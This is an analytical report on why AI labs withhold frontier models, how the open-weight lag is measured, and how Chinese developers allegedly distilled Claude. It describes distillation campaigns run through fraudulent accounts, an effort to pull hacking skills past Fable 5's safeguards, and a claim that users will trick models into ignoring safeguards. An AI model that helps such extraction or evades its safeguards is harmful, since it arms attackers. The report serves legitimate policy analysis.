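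Soon afterwards, *You Won't Have Access to the AI Frontier for Much Longer*, published in Romero's newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, made the more sweeping prediction that labs will have to stop selling frontier access because they cannot keep users from extracting dangerous knowledge from a model they can question. Sooner or later, it argues, a skilled user will trick the model into ignoring its safeguards, and if the model can, say, break widely used encryption, one success is enough to cause serious harm. Because developers do not fully know what their models can do, they cannot block every dangerous ability in advance. The piece adds that the labs need only "a good enough reason" to withdraw access, which suggests that safety would also make a convenient excuse.

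The argument is reasonable for an ability so dangerous that a single leak would be a disaster. Labs did not act as if they had reached that point in 2026, since they restricted the dangerous uses of Fable 5, Astra and Argon and sold access for other uses. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* covered the controversy two days after the Axios report but described no policy change. Neither company is known to have made internal-only deployment a general rule by the end of November.

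### Stated and unstated motives

The labs mostly cite misuse as their reason for holding models back. The table below lists their stated reasons separately from motives supported only by a report or indirect evidence.

| Motive | Cases where the lab gives it | Cases where other evidence suggests it |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by outsiders | GPT-2, Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-5.6, limited at the government's request |
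| Unreliable behaviour | GPT-6.1 Astra | Unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to employees |
| Cost of serving | None | Claude 3.5 Opus, according to rumour |
| Research advantage | None | Model 2, because of its heavy internal use |
| Ordinary testing or development | GPT-4, Model 2 | Gemini 3.5 Pro, perhaps |
| No clear reason given | OpenAI's mathematics model | |

No lab in these cases gave a longer lead over followers as its reason. OpenAI came closest with GPT-4, when it cited competition as a reason for keeping the training details secret. This is only weak evidence about motives, because a lab that wanted to hold rivals back would gain little by saying so and might attract regulators. Still, the topic is hardly taboo, since Amodei openly argued in his essay on DeepSeek that the United States should keep its lead over China, though by restricting chip exports.

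Labs have since released every model they held back citing the risk of misuse, at least in a version with safeguards. The two models still held back are Model 2 and the mathematics model, for which the companies cite no particular danger. So far, a stated safety reason has been a fairly good sign that customers would get something comparable within months. However, there are few cases, and the two unresolved ones are recent.

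The abilities a lab withholds can help outsiders judge its motives, beyond the explanation it gives. A lab that worries about misuse should restrict the dangerous abilities and sell the rest once it can separate them, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all did with cybersecurity. If the lab wants to protect its research advantage, it would hold back the ability to do AI research. OpenAI seems to have released that ability in November. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra is the company's first public model with a "high" rating for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. If this is right, OpenAI sold a model that it considered a substantial help in AI research, with more monitoring and stricter filters. It may still have had a better model in-house.

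A lab's internal use of a model is weaker evidence of why the lab withheld it. Internal use is consistent with the lab's explanation if the model is dangerous only in the wrong hands. It would be harder to reconcile with a claim that the model can't be trusted to stay within its limits, unless the lab has much stronger controls internally than it could impose on customers. OpenAI's pauses in its own work and training in August and September therefore make its concern about behaviour more credible, since it lost research time as well as sales.

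Commercial motives are also hard to rule out. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes them as trying to convince investors that their businesses were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe. A well-publicised delay can help with both, because it advertises the model's power and the company's caution. But according to Axios, some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to talk less about the dangers, so not every investor thought the warnings were good for business.

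Even a lab that withholds a model for sincere reasons gains power over others. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* said in June that "Deciding who gets access to frontier AI models is a new form of power". The clearest evidence that a lab wanted to protect its lead would be that it kept a model internal when it had adequate safeguards and enough chips to serve customers, and the model would still sell well. None of the cases to date clearly meets those conditions, and outsiders know too little about Model 2 and the mathematics model to tell.

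## How far open-weight models lag, and what withholding does to the measurement

According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models were about four or about six months behind the best closed models in the first five months of 2026, depending on how strictly one judges a match. Both figures exclude models that the labs kept to themselves, so withholding directly affects the measured lag.

### How Epoch calculates the lag

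Epoch AI went through the same steps for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026.

1. It found the open-weight model with the highest ECI score up to that day.
2. It looked up which model had led the whole field on each earlier date.
3. It picked the latest date on which the leader was not significantly better than the open-weight model.
4. It counted the days since that date.

The lag is the average of these daily counts.

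The third step needs a test for "significantly better" because every ECI score is an estimate from a limited set of benchmark results. Epoch draws many random samples from its results, allowing repeats, and recalculates all the scores from each sample. If the open-weight model beats the old leader in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch counts it as having plausibly caught up. This generous rule gives an average lag of four months. If Epoch instead requires the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher than the old leader's, the lag is six months.

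On 28 May, for example, Kimi K2.6 had the highest score of any open-weight model, at 151.6. That is above GPT-5 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which Google released on 18 November 2025. Under the strict rule, the match can be no later than 17 November, so the lag on 28 May was at least 6.3 months. Under the generous rule, Kimi K2.6 might also match GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2), which other models overtook in early February. In that case, the lag was 3.7 months.

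GPT-5 and Kimi K2.6 were released eight and a half months apart, but Epoch starts counting the lag only on the last day the old leader was still good enough to lead.

Epoch also measures the gap in points, by subtracting the best open-weight score from the best score overall on each day. The gap averaged 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch has estimated that the frontier gains about 15 points a year. At that pace, gaining 8 points takes 6.4 months (8 ÷ 15 × 12), and the interval of 7 to 11 points becomes 5.6 to 8.8 months.

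The result is close to the strict figure because both compare best-estimate scores without allowing for error. The generous rule does allow for error, in effect ignoring about 3 points of an open-weight model's 8-point deficit, since four months at 15 points a year is only 5 points.

Converting points to months is rough because the frontier does not move at a steady pace. Epoch's rate of 15 points a year includes a large jump to the first reasoning models in late 2024. Epoch compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

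### Why other estimates differ

Other estimates for 2026 range from about two to ten months. Much of that spread remains even when everyone tests the same model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and at least four groups compared it with older closed models.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested GLM-5.2's hacking ability in two ways, described in its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The first test has 70 "narrow" tasks that each require a specific skill, such as attacking a web application or breaking encryption, and the model gets five attempts at each. The second uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the model has to attack from start to finish by itself. One range has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks, but only the older Opus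 4.5 on the ranges. In the 32-step attack, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rates the model about level with GPT-5.2 overall and with Opus 4.6 in hacking. CAISI used nine current benchmarks in hacking, programming, science and mathematics, along with some older results.

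The two other comparisons come from outside government. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) charts the lag over time using the Intelligence Index from the company Artificial Analysis, which combines many benchmarks as the ECI does. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from SemiAnalysis, combines four tests of the work people now give to AI agents, such as programming and web research.

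| Evaluator | Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched or passed | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Narrow hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI | All subjects | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Agent tasks | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
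| AISI | Cyber ranges | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |

The estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, are even further apart. The model lags the frontier by 2.2 months on the Artificial Analysis index, five months on AISI's narrow tasks, and about eight months by CAISI's estimate.

Part of the difference probably comes from the length of the tasks. GLM-5.2 did worse relative to its closed rivals when it had to plan and act over many steps, and DeepSeek V4 Pro also fell further behind on the ranges. But AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them. AISI also did not tune its set-up for the open-weight models, so it may slightly underrate them.

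The measured lag also seems to depend on whether developers can see the test in advance. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would make the lag two months at most. But GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI benchmark in which models rewrite a program in another programming language. It scored 42%, while GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The two models scored within about a point of each other on three published tests of school-level competition mathematics, though those tests are now too easy to separate strong models. The difference was also small, at 75% to 81%, on SWE-Bench Verified, a published programming test on which a perfect score is harder to reach.

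A developer can raise its score on a published benchmark by training on many similar tasks, without improving much at anything else. Epoch gives this as one of two reasons its estimate of the lag may be too low. Open-weight models trail by roughly 4 to 6 months on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on eight private ones. Some of that difference may arise because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

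Two later results from Epoch AI fall in the middle of the range. Its page *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026, GLM-5.3 trailed closed models by six to seven months on an index of hacking ability. In a September test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, open-weight models trailed by about seven months.

The shortest widely quoted estimate of the lag, 13 weeks, comes from a paper by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, which Eastwood summarises for MIT Sloan in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* Nagle and Yue found that open models reached about 90% of closed models' performance when they came out, and usually closed the remaining gap within 13 weeks of the closed model's release. They relied on Artificial Analysis scores and on LM Arena, a site where people vote for the answer they prefer. A model can win such votes without being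 able to do harder work. The paper also describes an earlier period, since its usage data run from May to September 2025. Epoch AI found much the same lag, three months, for January 2023 to October 2025.

A reasonable central estimate for how far open-weight models lag in 2026 is about six months. Estimates well below that mostly rely on public benchmarks or a generous rule for what counts as a match.

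### Whether the lag is shrinking

Three of these sources report that open-weight models are catching up faster. Nagle and Yue report a lag of 13 weeks, down from 27 a year earlier. AISI reports four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Cloutier and colleagues make the boldest claim, that the catch-up time has halved with each era of AI development.

One analysis divides the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measures how long open models took to match the closed model that began each era. In the first era, GPT-3.5 Turbo kept its lead until Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. The second era began with OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model, which an updated DeepSeek R1 matched after 8.5 months. The third era, that of agents, began with Claude Opus 4.5, which Kimi K2.6 passed after 4.8 months.

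The last halving depends on treating Opus 4.5 as the start of the era. The article uses that model because users found it so reliable, although GPT-5.2 did better on the article's own tests. GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, so if the era starts with GPT-5.2, the catch-up time fell by less than a third.

Closed labs also release models more often now. Cloutier and colleagues put the average interval between frontier releases at 120 days in the reasoning era and 51 days in the agent era. An open model therefore took about two of the longer intervals to catch up with o1-preview and almost three of the shorter ones to catch up with Opus 4.5. Each new release may be a smaller step than before, but an open model that matches a closed one sooner can still be several releases behind.

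By contrast, Epoch's estimate of the lag rose from three months in the study that ended in October 2025 to four in early 2026. The gap in points went from about 7 to 8, but these figures are hard to compare because Epoch recalculates old scores as new results come in. For example, o3 was 4 to 6 points behind GPT-5 in the October 2025 edition but less than 3 points behind in the May 2026 edition. Results on the 17 benchmarks, public and private alike, suggest that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

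These trends conflict, so the evidence does not establish whether the lag was shrinking or growing by 2026. Comparisons of individual models do not settle the question either. Kimi K3, from July 2026, scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the SemiAnalysis tests, which would mean no lag, but SemiAnalysis's staff still preferred Fable for their daily work. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly below the most recent frontier models in hacking.

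Most of these estimates also miss recent jumps, because they measure the time between an open-weight model and the earlier closed model it has matched. If a closed lab makes an unusually large advance, the resulting delay enters the figures only once an open-weight model has caught up. When Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April 2026, AISI observed some of the largest jumps since it began testing. It warns that GLM-5.2's results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

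### What withholding does to the gap

Epoch's second reason for thinking its estimate is too low is that labs do not always release their most capable models. Its index includes only models with enough public benchmark results, and a model that outsiders can't test has few or none.

CAISI had access to Mythos Preview, so its results give some idea of how much one withheld model can add to the measured lead over open-weight models. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, and GPT-5.5, the best generally available model in CAISI's comparison, scored 41%. Mythos Preview scored 57%, which widens the gap from 19 percentage points to 36. On PortBench, including Mythos Preview widens the gap only from 36 points to 38. How much a comparison of public models understates the lead therefore depends heavily on which ability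 it measures.

As an invented example, suppose the best closed model scores 160 on the ECI, the best open-weight model scores 152, and both frontiers gain 15 points a year. At first the labs release every model as soon as they have it. Then they stop releasing models for six months but keep improving them internally.

| Situation | Best closed model on sale | Best internal model | Best open-weight model | Measured gap | Gap to the internal model |
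|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs release at once | 160 | 160 | 152 | 8 | 8 |
| Labs hold every model for six weeks | 158.3 | 160 | 152 | 6.3 | 8 |
| Labs have released nothing for six months | 160 | 167.5 | 159.5 | 0.5 | 8 |

After six months without a release, the measured gap has fallen from 8 points to 0.5, but only because the best released model is six months old. The best internal model has improved by the same 7.5 points as the open-weight models.

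The lag in months would change differently, and more misleadingly. Under Epoch's strict rule, it would still be 6.4 months at the end of the half-year, because the open-weight model would match closed models released just before the halt. About twelve days later, the open-weight model would reach 160, matching the best model on sale, and the lag would drop at once to zero. Under the generous rule, which allows a shortfall of about 3 points, the lag would stay at four months for the first four months and then drop to zero. A long halt could therefore leave the reported lag unchanged for months and then make it look as if open-weight models had suddenly closed the whole gap.

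A regular holding time has a smaller and steadier effect. If labs keep each model for six weeks, about as long as Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview before its partners did, the models on sale are always six weeks out of date. At 15 points a year, this takes 1.7 points off the measured gap and about 1.4 months off the lag. The measured lag stays at this lower level as long as the holding time doesn't change. Adding the holding time back corrects for this, so Epoch's strict six months would become a full lag of about seven and a half. This correction is smaller than the disagreement between tests, but a holding time of half a year would double the estimate.

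Cloutier and colleagues address a related objection that safety testing delays the release of closed models and so makes open ones seem to catch up faster. They reply that such delays are not new, and that GPT-4's was nearly twice as long as the one they estimate between Mythos and Fable 5. If those two cases were typical, adding the delays back would show the catch-up time falling even faster. But they are only two cases, and the article did not measure the catch-up time for either model.

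The measured lag in open weights is somewhat longer than the lag in what followers can build, because followers also publish some models' weights after launch and never publish others. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Z.ai also announced GLM-5.3 before its weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Alibaba offers Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an API.

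### What a shrinking gap can prove

The worked example assumes that withholding neither slows the followers nor speeds up the labs. If it does both, the labs might improve at 20 points a year during the six months without releases, and the followers at only 12. The internal frontier would then reach 170 and the best open-weight model 158, so the real gap would grow from 8 points to 12. The measured gap would still fall from 8 points to 2. It would stay at 8 only if the followers stopped improving.

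A shrinking public gap cannot show that withholding has failed, or that open-weight developers are approaching what the labs have in-house, because the gap would shrink either way. It becomes informative again when the labs resume releases. A return to the old 8-point gap would mean that open-weight developers kept pace without access to the withheld models, while a 12-point gap would mean that they fell behind.

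Even when a lab withholds models, the public lag measures how soon anyone can download abilities that customers had to buy from a closed lab. AISI treats it as the time defenders have to prepare before attackers can run a similar model without safeguards. The start date depends on the defender. A company with early access to Mythos Preview could start in April 2026, while most others had to wait for a general release. A shorter public lag gives those others less time, even if the lab's private lead has not changed.

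The rate at which followers' own scores rise is a better guide than the gap to whether withholding hurts them. In Epoch's table, the best open-weight score rose 9.4 points in the eleven months from DeepSeek R1's update of May 2025 to Kimi K2.6. The best closed score rose 12.1 points in the twelve months from o3 to GPT-5.5 Pro. These baseline rates, about 10.5 points a year for open-weight models and 12 for closed ones, mostly predate spring 2026, when labs began to hold back strong models more often.

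If open-weight models then slowed to 6 or 7 points a year while closed labs withheld their best models, that would be some evidence that followers had lost something they needed. The effect of withholding would still be hard to separate from other causes, such as a shortage of chips. Because the error band around each score is about ten points wide, we would probably need more than a year of results to be confident that the pace had changed.

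## Distillation: how followers train on a released model, and how much it helps them

When a lab keeps a model internal, followers cannot train on its answers. How much that slows them depends on how much distillation helps them. Some practitioners consider distillation a useful head start, while the US government calls it the core of Chinese developers' strategy.

### How distillation works

A follower distils a stronger model in three steps.

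1. It chooses prompts that call for the ability it wants, such as programming tasks or mathematics problems.
2. It sends them to the stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers.
3. It trains its own model, the student, to give those answers a high probability.

Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token it knows. Let S(v | c) be the probability that the student gives to token v after the context c, which is the prompt plus the answer so far. If the teacher's answer consists of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

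loss = − Σₜ log S(yₜ | cₜ)

If the teacher's next word is "Canberra", the loss rises by 0.69 when the student gave that word a probability of 0.5, but by only 0.11 when it gave 0.9. Reducing the loss over billions of tokens makes the student write increasingly like the teacher.

In its original technical sense, distillation uses the teacher's full probabilities, T(v | c), and not just the words it happened to choose. The student then learns to reduce

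loss = Σₜ Σᵥ T(v | cₜ) · log [T(v | cₜ) ÷ S(v | cₜ)]

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. If the teacher gives "Canberra" 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.06, the student can learn both numbers from one example. But APIs do not show customers the probabilities this method needs, as Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. So followers have to train on text.

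Both methods push the student towards the same result, because the text loss, averaged over many answers sampled from the teacher, equals the KL loss plus a constant that does not depend on the student. Text is a noisier signal, so a follower without the teacher's probabilities needs more examples.

A newer method, on-policy distillation, also needs the teacher's probabilities. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) explains that the student writes an answer and the teacher rates every token, usually through a KL loss. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how developers use this on their own models. DeepSeek, for example, trains a separate expert model for each subject and distils them into one. Alibaba's Qwen team reported better results than with reinforcement learning, using about a tenth of the computing time. A lab can use these methods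 on a model it keeps internal, but followers would get only the model's text even if the lab released it.

A student model learns much more if the training text includes the teacher's reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes an experiment with a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, and three commercial teachers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The student solved 3% of grade-school mathematics problems after training on questions and final answers alone, and 52% to 55% after training on the teachers' written reasoning. It had solved under 1% before any training, which suggests that part of what it learned was how to set out an answer. On harder competition problems, the reasoning raised its score only from 11% to between 12% and 16%. Summaries of the reasoning helped less than the full text, which is one reason labs now hide or summarise their models' chains of thought.

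The amount of text has also grown. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* lists two public training sets with about a million prompts each. Tülu 3, from 2024, has about 500 million tokens, or roughly 500 per prompt. OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 set built to teach reasoning, has about 10 billion, or roughly 8,000 per prompt.

### Help with reinforcement learning

Followers also use strong models to support reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The student has to learn from its own attempts, so a teacher's answers can't replace this stage, but a teacher can make it cheaper.

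Distillation can help a student succeed more often when it later learns from its own attempts. In an invented example, a student solves one task in a thousand, so it needs about 1,000 attempts for each success it can learn from. If it first trains on a teacher's answers and its success rate rises to one in twenty, it needs only about 20. A follower without a teacher could still make the 1,000 attempts, but it would pay for far more computing.

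A strong model can also write training tasks and grade attempts at them. Reinforcement learning needs many thousands of varied tasks, each with a way to tell success from failure. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but an essay or a research plan needs a judge. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Z.ai used Claude to write tasks, solutions and tests, and to judge other models' outputs. Xiaomi used Claude to rebuild the programming environments its own users had been working in.

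Anthropic also reports uses of Claude that aren't distillation. It says Alibaba used Claude to help build its training infrastructure and research new model designs, and SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. Using a released model this way would raise these developers' research multiplier even if they never trained on its outputs.

### The campaigns Anthropic reported

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says they generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers allegedly used resellers that run thousands of accounts at once.

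MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges, mostly on programming and using software tools. Moonshot collected material on reasoning, programming and operating a computer. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria and asked it to write out the reasoning behind finished answers.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If this account is accurate, a follower can start learning from a new model almost as soon as it is released, and evidently considers the switch worthwhile.

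Anthropic published much larger counts in September.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Z.ai | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
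| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

Not all of the exchanges are training examples. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned its answers as their own, and saved at least some of them for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

These figures come from Anthropic, and outsiders cannot check them against its logs. The company competes with the developers it accuses and uses the campaigns to argue for controls on chip exports. It says it identified each developer with high confidence from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, noted that Anthropic had announced no lawsuits, where a court might have tested the evidence. He also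 wrote that the reaction online was sceptical, partly because Anthropic had itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a case over books it downloaded without permission.

The accused companies have said little. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In June, Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

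China's government has replied more fully. On 8 September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. The next day, the Commerce Ministry in Beijing said the accusation had no basis in evidence or law. It called distillation a neutral technique that American developers also use on Chinese models, according to National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). Now Finance's *【AI大戰】Anthropic:阿里「蒸餾」攻擊最猛烈 月之暗面借Claude「過橋」* (2026) reported that the Foreign Ministry rejected Anthropic's September report as a distortion and a smear.

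Several followers probably trained on Claude's answers, since Anthropic's account is detailed and the ministries defended the practice as well as denying the charge. The exact numbers are less certain, and they don't measure how much the followers' models improved.

### How much distillation helps

In the best-known experiment, DeepSeek used its own R1 model to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports the results on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

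| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

(Active parameters are those a model uses for each token. R1 has many more in total.)

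The largest student came close to its teacher, R1. The smallest kept most of R1's score on MATH but little more than a third of its score on AIME, a harder test. An easy test can therefore make a distilled model look much closer to its teacher than it is.

This experiment probably used ordinary training on R1's text, as Hugging Face says. Epoch AI says it used R1's full probabilities, but its own essay mentions a training set of 800,000 written examples. A follower could therefore repeat the method with any model whose reasoning it can obtain.

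It wouldn't need much data. At about 5,000 tokens each, the 800,000 examples come to 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. Lambert's estimate for MiniMax and Moonshot together is 150 to 400 billion, which he thought could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training. If Anthropic's September figures are right, the quantity of data no longer limits the largest campaigns. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain about 1.5 trillion tokens, using Epoch AI's assumption of 10,000 tokens per exchange.

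Epoch AI estimates the benefit of distillation by how much compute it saves. The Qwen students needed several times less pre-training compute to reach their GPQA scores, and over a hundred times less for MATH. Both tests are narrow, though, and savings across many abilities seem smaller. Olmo 3, an open model from Lambert's institute, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of its training method.

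The essay tentatively concludes that distillation can let a follower get several times as much out of its compute, but that this probably isn't enough to make up for a tenfold gap in compute. The actual gap may be larger, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

Lambert doubts a larger effect mainly because the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, where most of the computing goes into generating the student's own attempts, which a teacher cannot do for it. In February he wrote in Interconnects that distillation was not a crucial factor in Chinese models' abilities, and especially not one whose effect on the lag would be easy to measure. He seems to have been undecided, though. Six days before Anthropic's announcement, he had written in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) that a large portion of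 open developers' catching up was due to constant distillation, but that distillation seemed less relevant as reinforcement learning grew.

By August he was more definite. *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* argues that distillation mostly seeds a model's reasoning early in post-training and that its effect is declining. Distillation helps most when a developer enters a field where it has little to build on, such as research-level physics, where American labs are far ahead. He also reports that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, because its answers can be hard to fit into another model's training. He based part of his argument on DeepSeek and others having used Claude in very small amounts to support reinforcement learning. Anthropic published larger figures a month later, which weakens that point but not the rest of the argument.

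Beren (2026), whose company Zyphra also distils, dissents more sharply in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*. He argues that losing access to American models would not massively hamper Chinese developers. They could pay Chinese experts to write out solutions, as American labs pay theirs, or start reinforcement learning without any examples. DeepSeek started that way when it developed R1, although this was less efficient and the model had some quirks. Beren thinks that building varied tasks and reliable checks is harder, and that a developer has to do this for itself.

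Some experimental evidence supports this. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two models built on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base, one trained by distillation and the other by reinforcement learning. The model trained by reinforcement learning reasoned more accurately. But the comparison provides little evidence about the usual practice of combining the two methods, or about long tasks that a base model can hardly begin.

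The US government takes the opposite view. In their September advisory, the three agencies said distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains in programming, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gave no figures. A White House memorandum in April said distilled models appear comparable to the original on selected tests but don't match its full performance. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer always true, and gave the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM 5.1 as an example.

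Nobody appears to have measured distillation's effect on the lag directly. That would require a follower to train the same model with and without the teacher's answers and publish both results. Release dates are a rough substitute. Lambert concludes that Claude Fable 5, on sale from June 2026, probably came too late to be used in training GLM-5.2, released the same month, or Kimi K3, released in July. Even so, Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's agent tests. US officials accused Moonshot of using distillation to build Kimi K3, but researchers told the South China Morning Post that evidence was lacking (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

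Kimi K3 suggests that a follower can get close to a new model, at least on some tests, without using that model as its teacher. It does not show that a follower could do so without any teacher, since Moonshot may have learned a great deal from older versions of Claude. Withholding a new model deprives followers only of its advantage over the older teachers they can still use, which is smaller than the whole benefit of distillation.

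### What withholding takes away

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a lab's staff start using a new model on 1 January. A follower that can buy access needs five months to collect the model's answers, train on them and finish its own reinforcement learning. Without access, it would match the model in nine months by other means, including distillation from older models.

| Holding time | Match using the new model as teacher | Match by other means | Public lag | Full lag | Delay from withholding |
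|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 June | 1 October | 5 months | 5 months | None |
| 3 months | 1 September | 1 October | 5 months | 8 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | 1 December | 1 October | 3 months | 9 months | 4 months |
| Never released | Never | 1 October | None | 9 months | 4 months |

The follower matches the model by whichever means is faster, so

full lag = the smaller of (holding time + 5 months) and 9 months

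Holding the model for three months delays the follower by three months, because it starts the same work three months later. Holding it for six months delays the follower by only four, because by then it no longer needs the model. A temporary hold therefore delays a follower on this route by at most the holding time or the time that access would have saved (four months in this example), whichever is shorter. If Beren is right, access saves little time and even a permanent hold would delay followers only slightly, but if the US agencies are right, the saving could be large.

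The limit assumes that a follower can start using a new teacher at any time. A developer that has already fixed the data for a large training run might miss the new model by a week and have to wait months for the next run. MiniMax's quick switch suggests that followers can often avoid that wait.

The lag that outsiders measure may not show the delay. When the lab in the example holds its model for three months, the full lag grows from five months to eight, but the public lag stays at five. If the follower made no use of the new model, the public lag would shrink instead, as in the earlier GPT-5 example. If labs started to hold models for longer and the public lag stayed the same, that would be some evidence that followers depended on access to the models, provided outsiders knew the holding times.

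If a lab holds back every model for three months, the delay does not accumulate, and followers' models are each at most three months late. If the lab never releases a particular model, followers cannot train on it, but they can still train on its successors if those go on sale. If all the leading labs stop releasing new models, the best available teacher stays the same while the internal models improve. Followers soon learn all they can from that teacher and then have to progress without new ones. If that made them 10% slower than the labs, they would fall a further 1.2 months behind every year.

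Followers are likely to fall back on whatever models they can still access. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only selected partners can use. Z.ai tried to collect hacking skills from Fable 5, but Fable 5's safeguards got in the way, so employees turned to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American lab's leading model. They mainly used Opus 4.6 to grade the other model's answers, which suggests that a grader need not be the newest model. Withholding a model therefore probably hurts followers more by denying them its answers to train on than by denying them a grader. It effectively stops limiting them once any lab releases a model that is about as useful for training.

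Followers can also train on the output of open-weight models. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its Inkling model. Followers can learn from each other this way, but the leading follower gains less from it.

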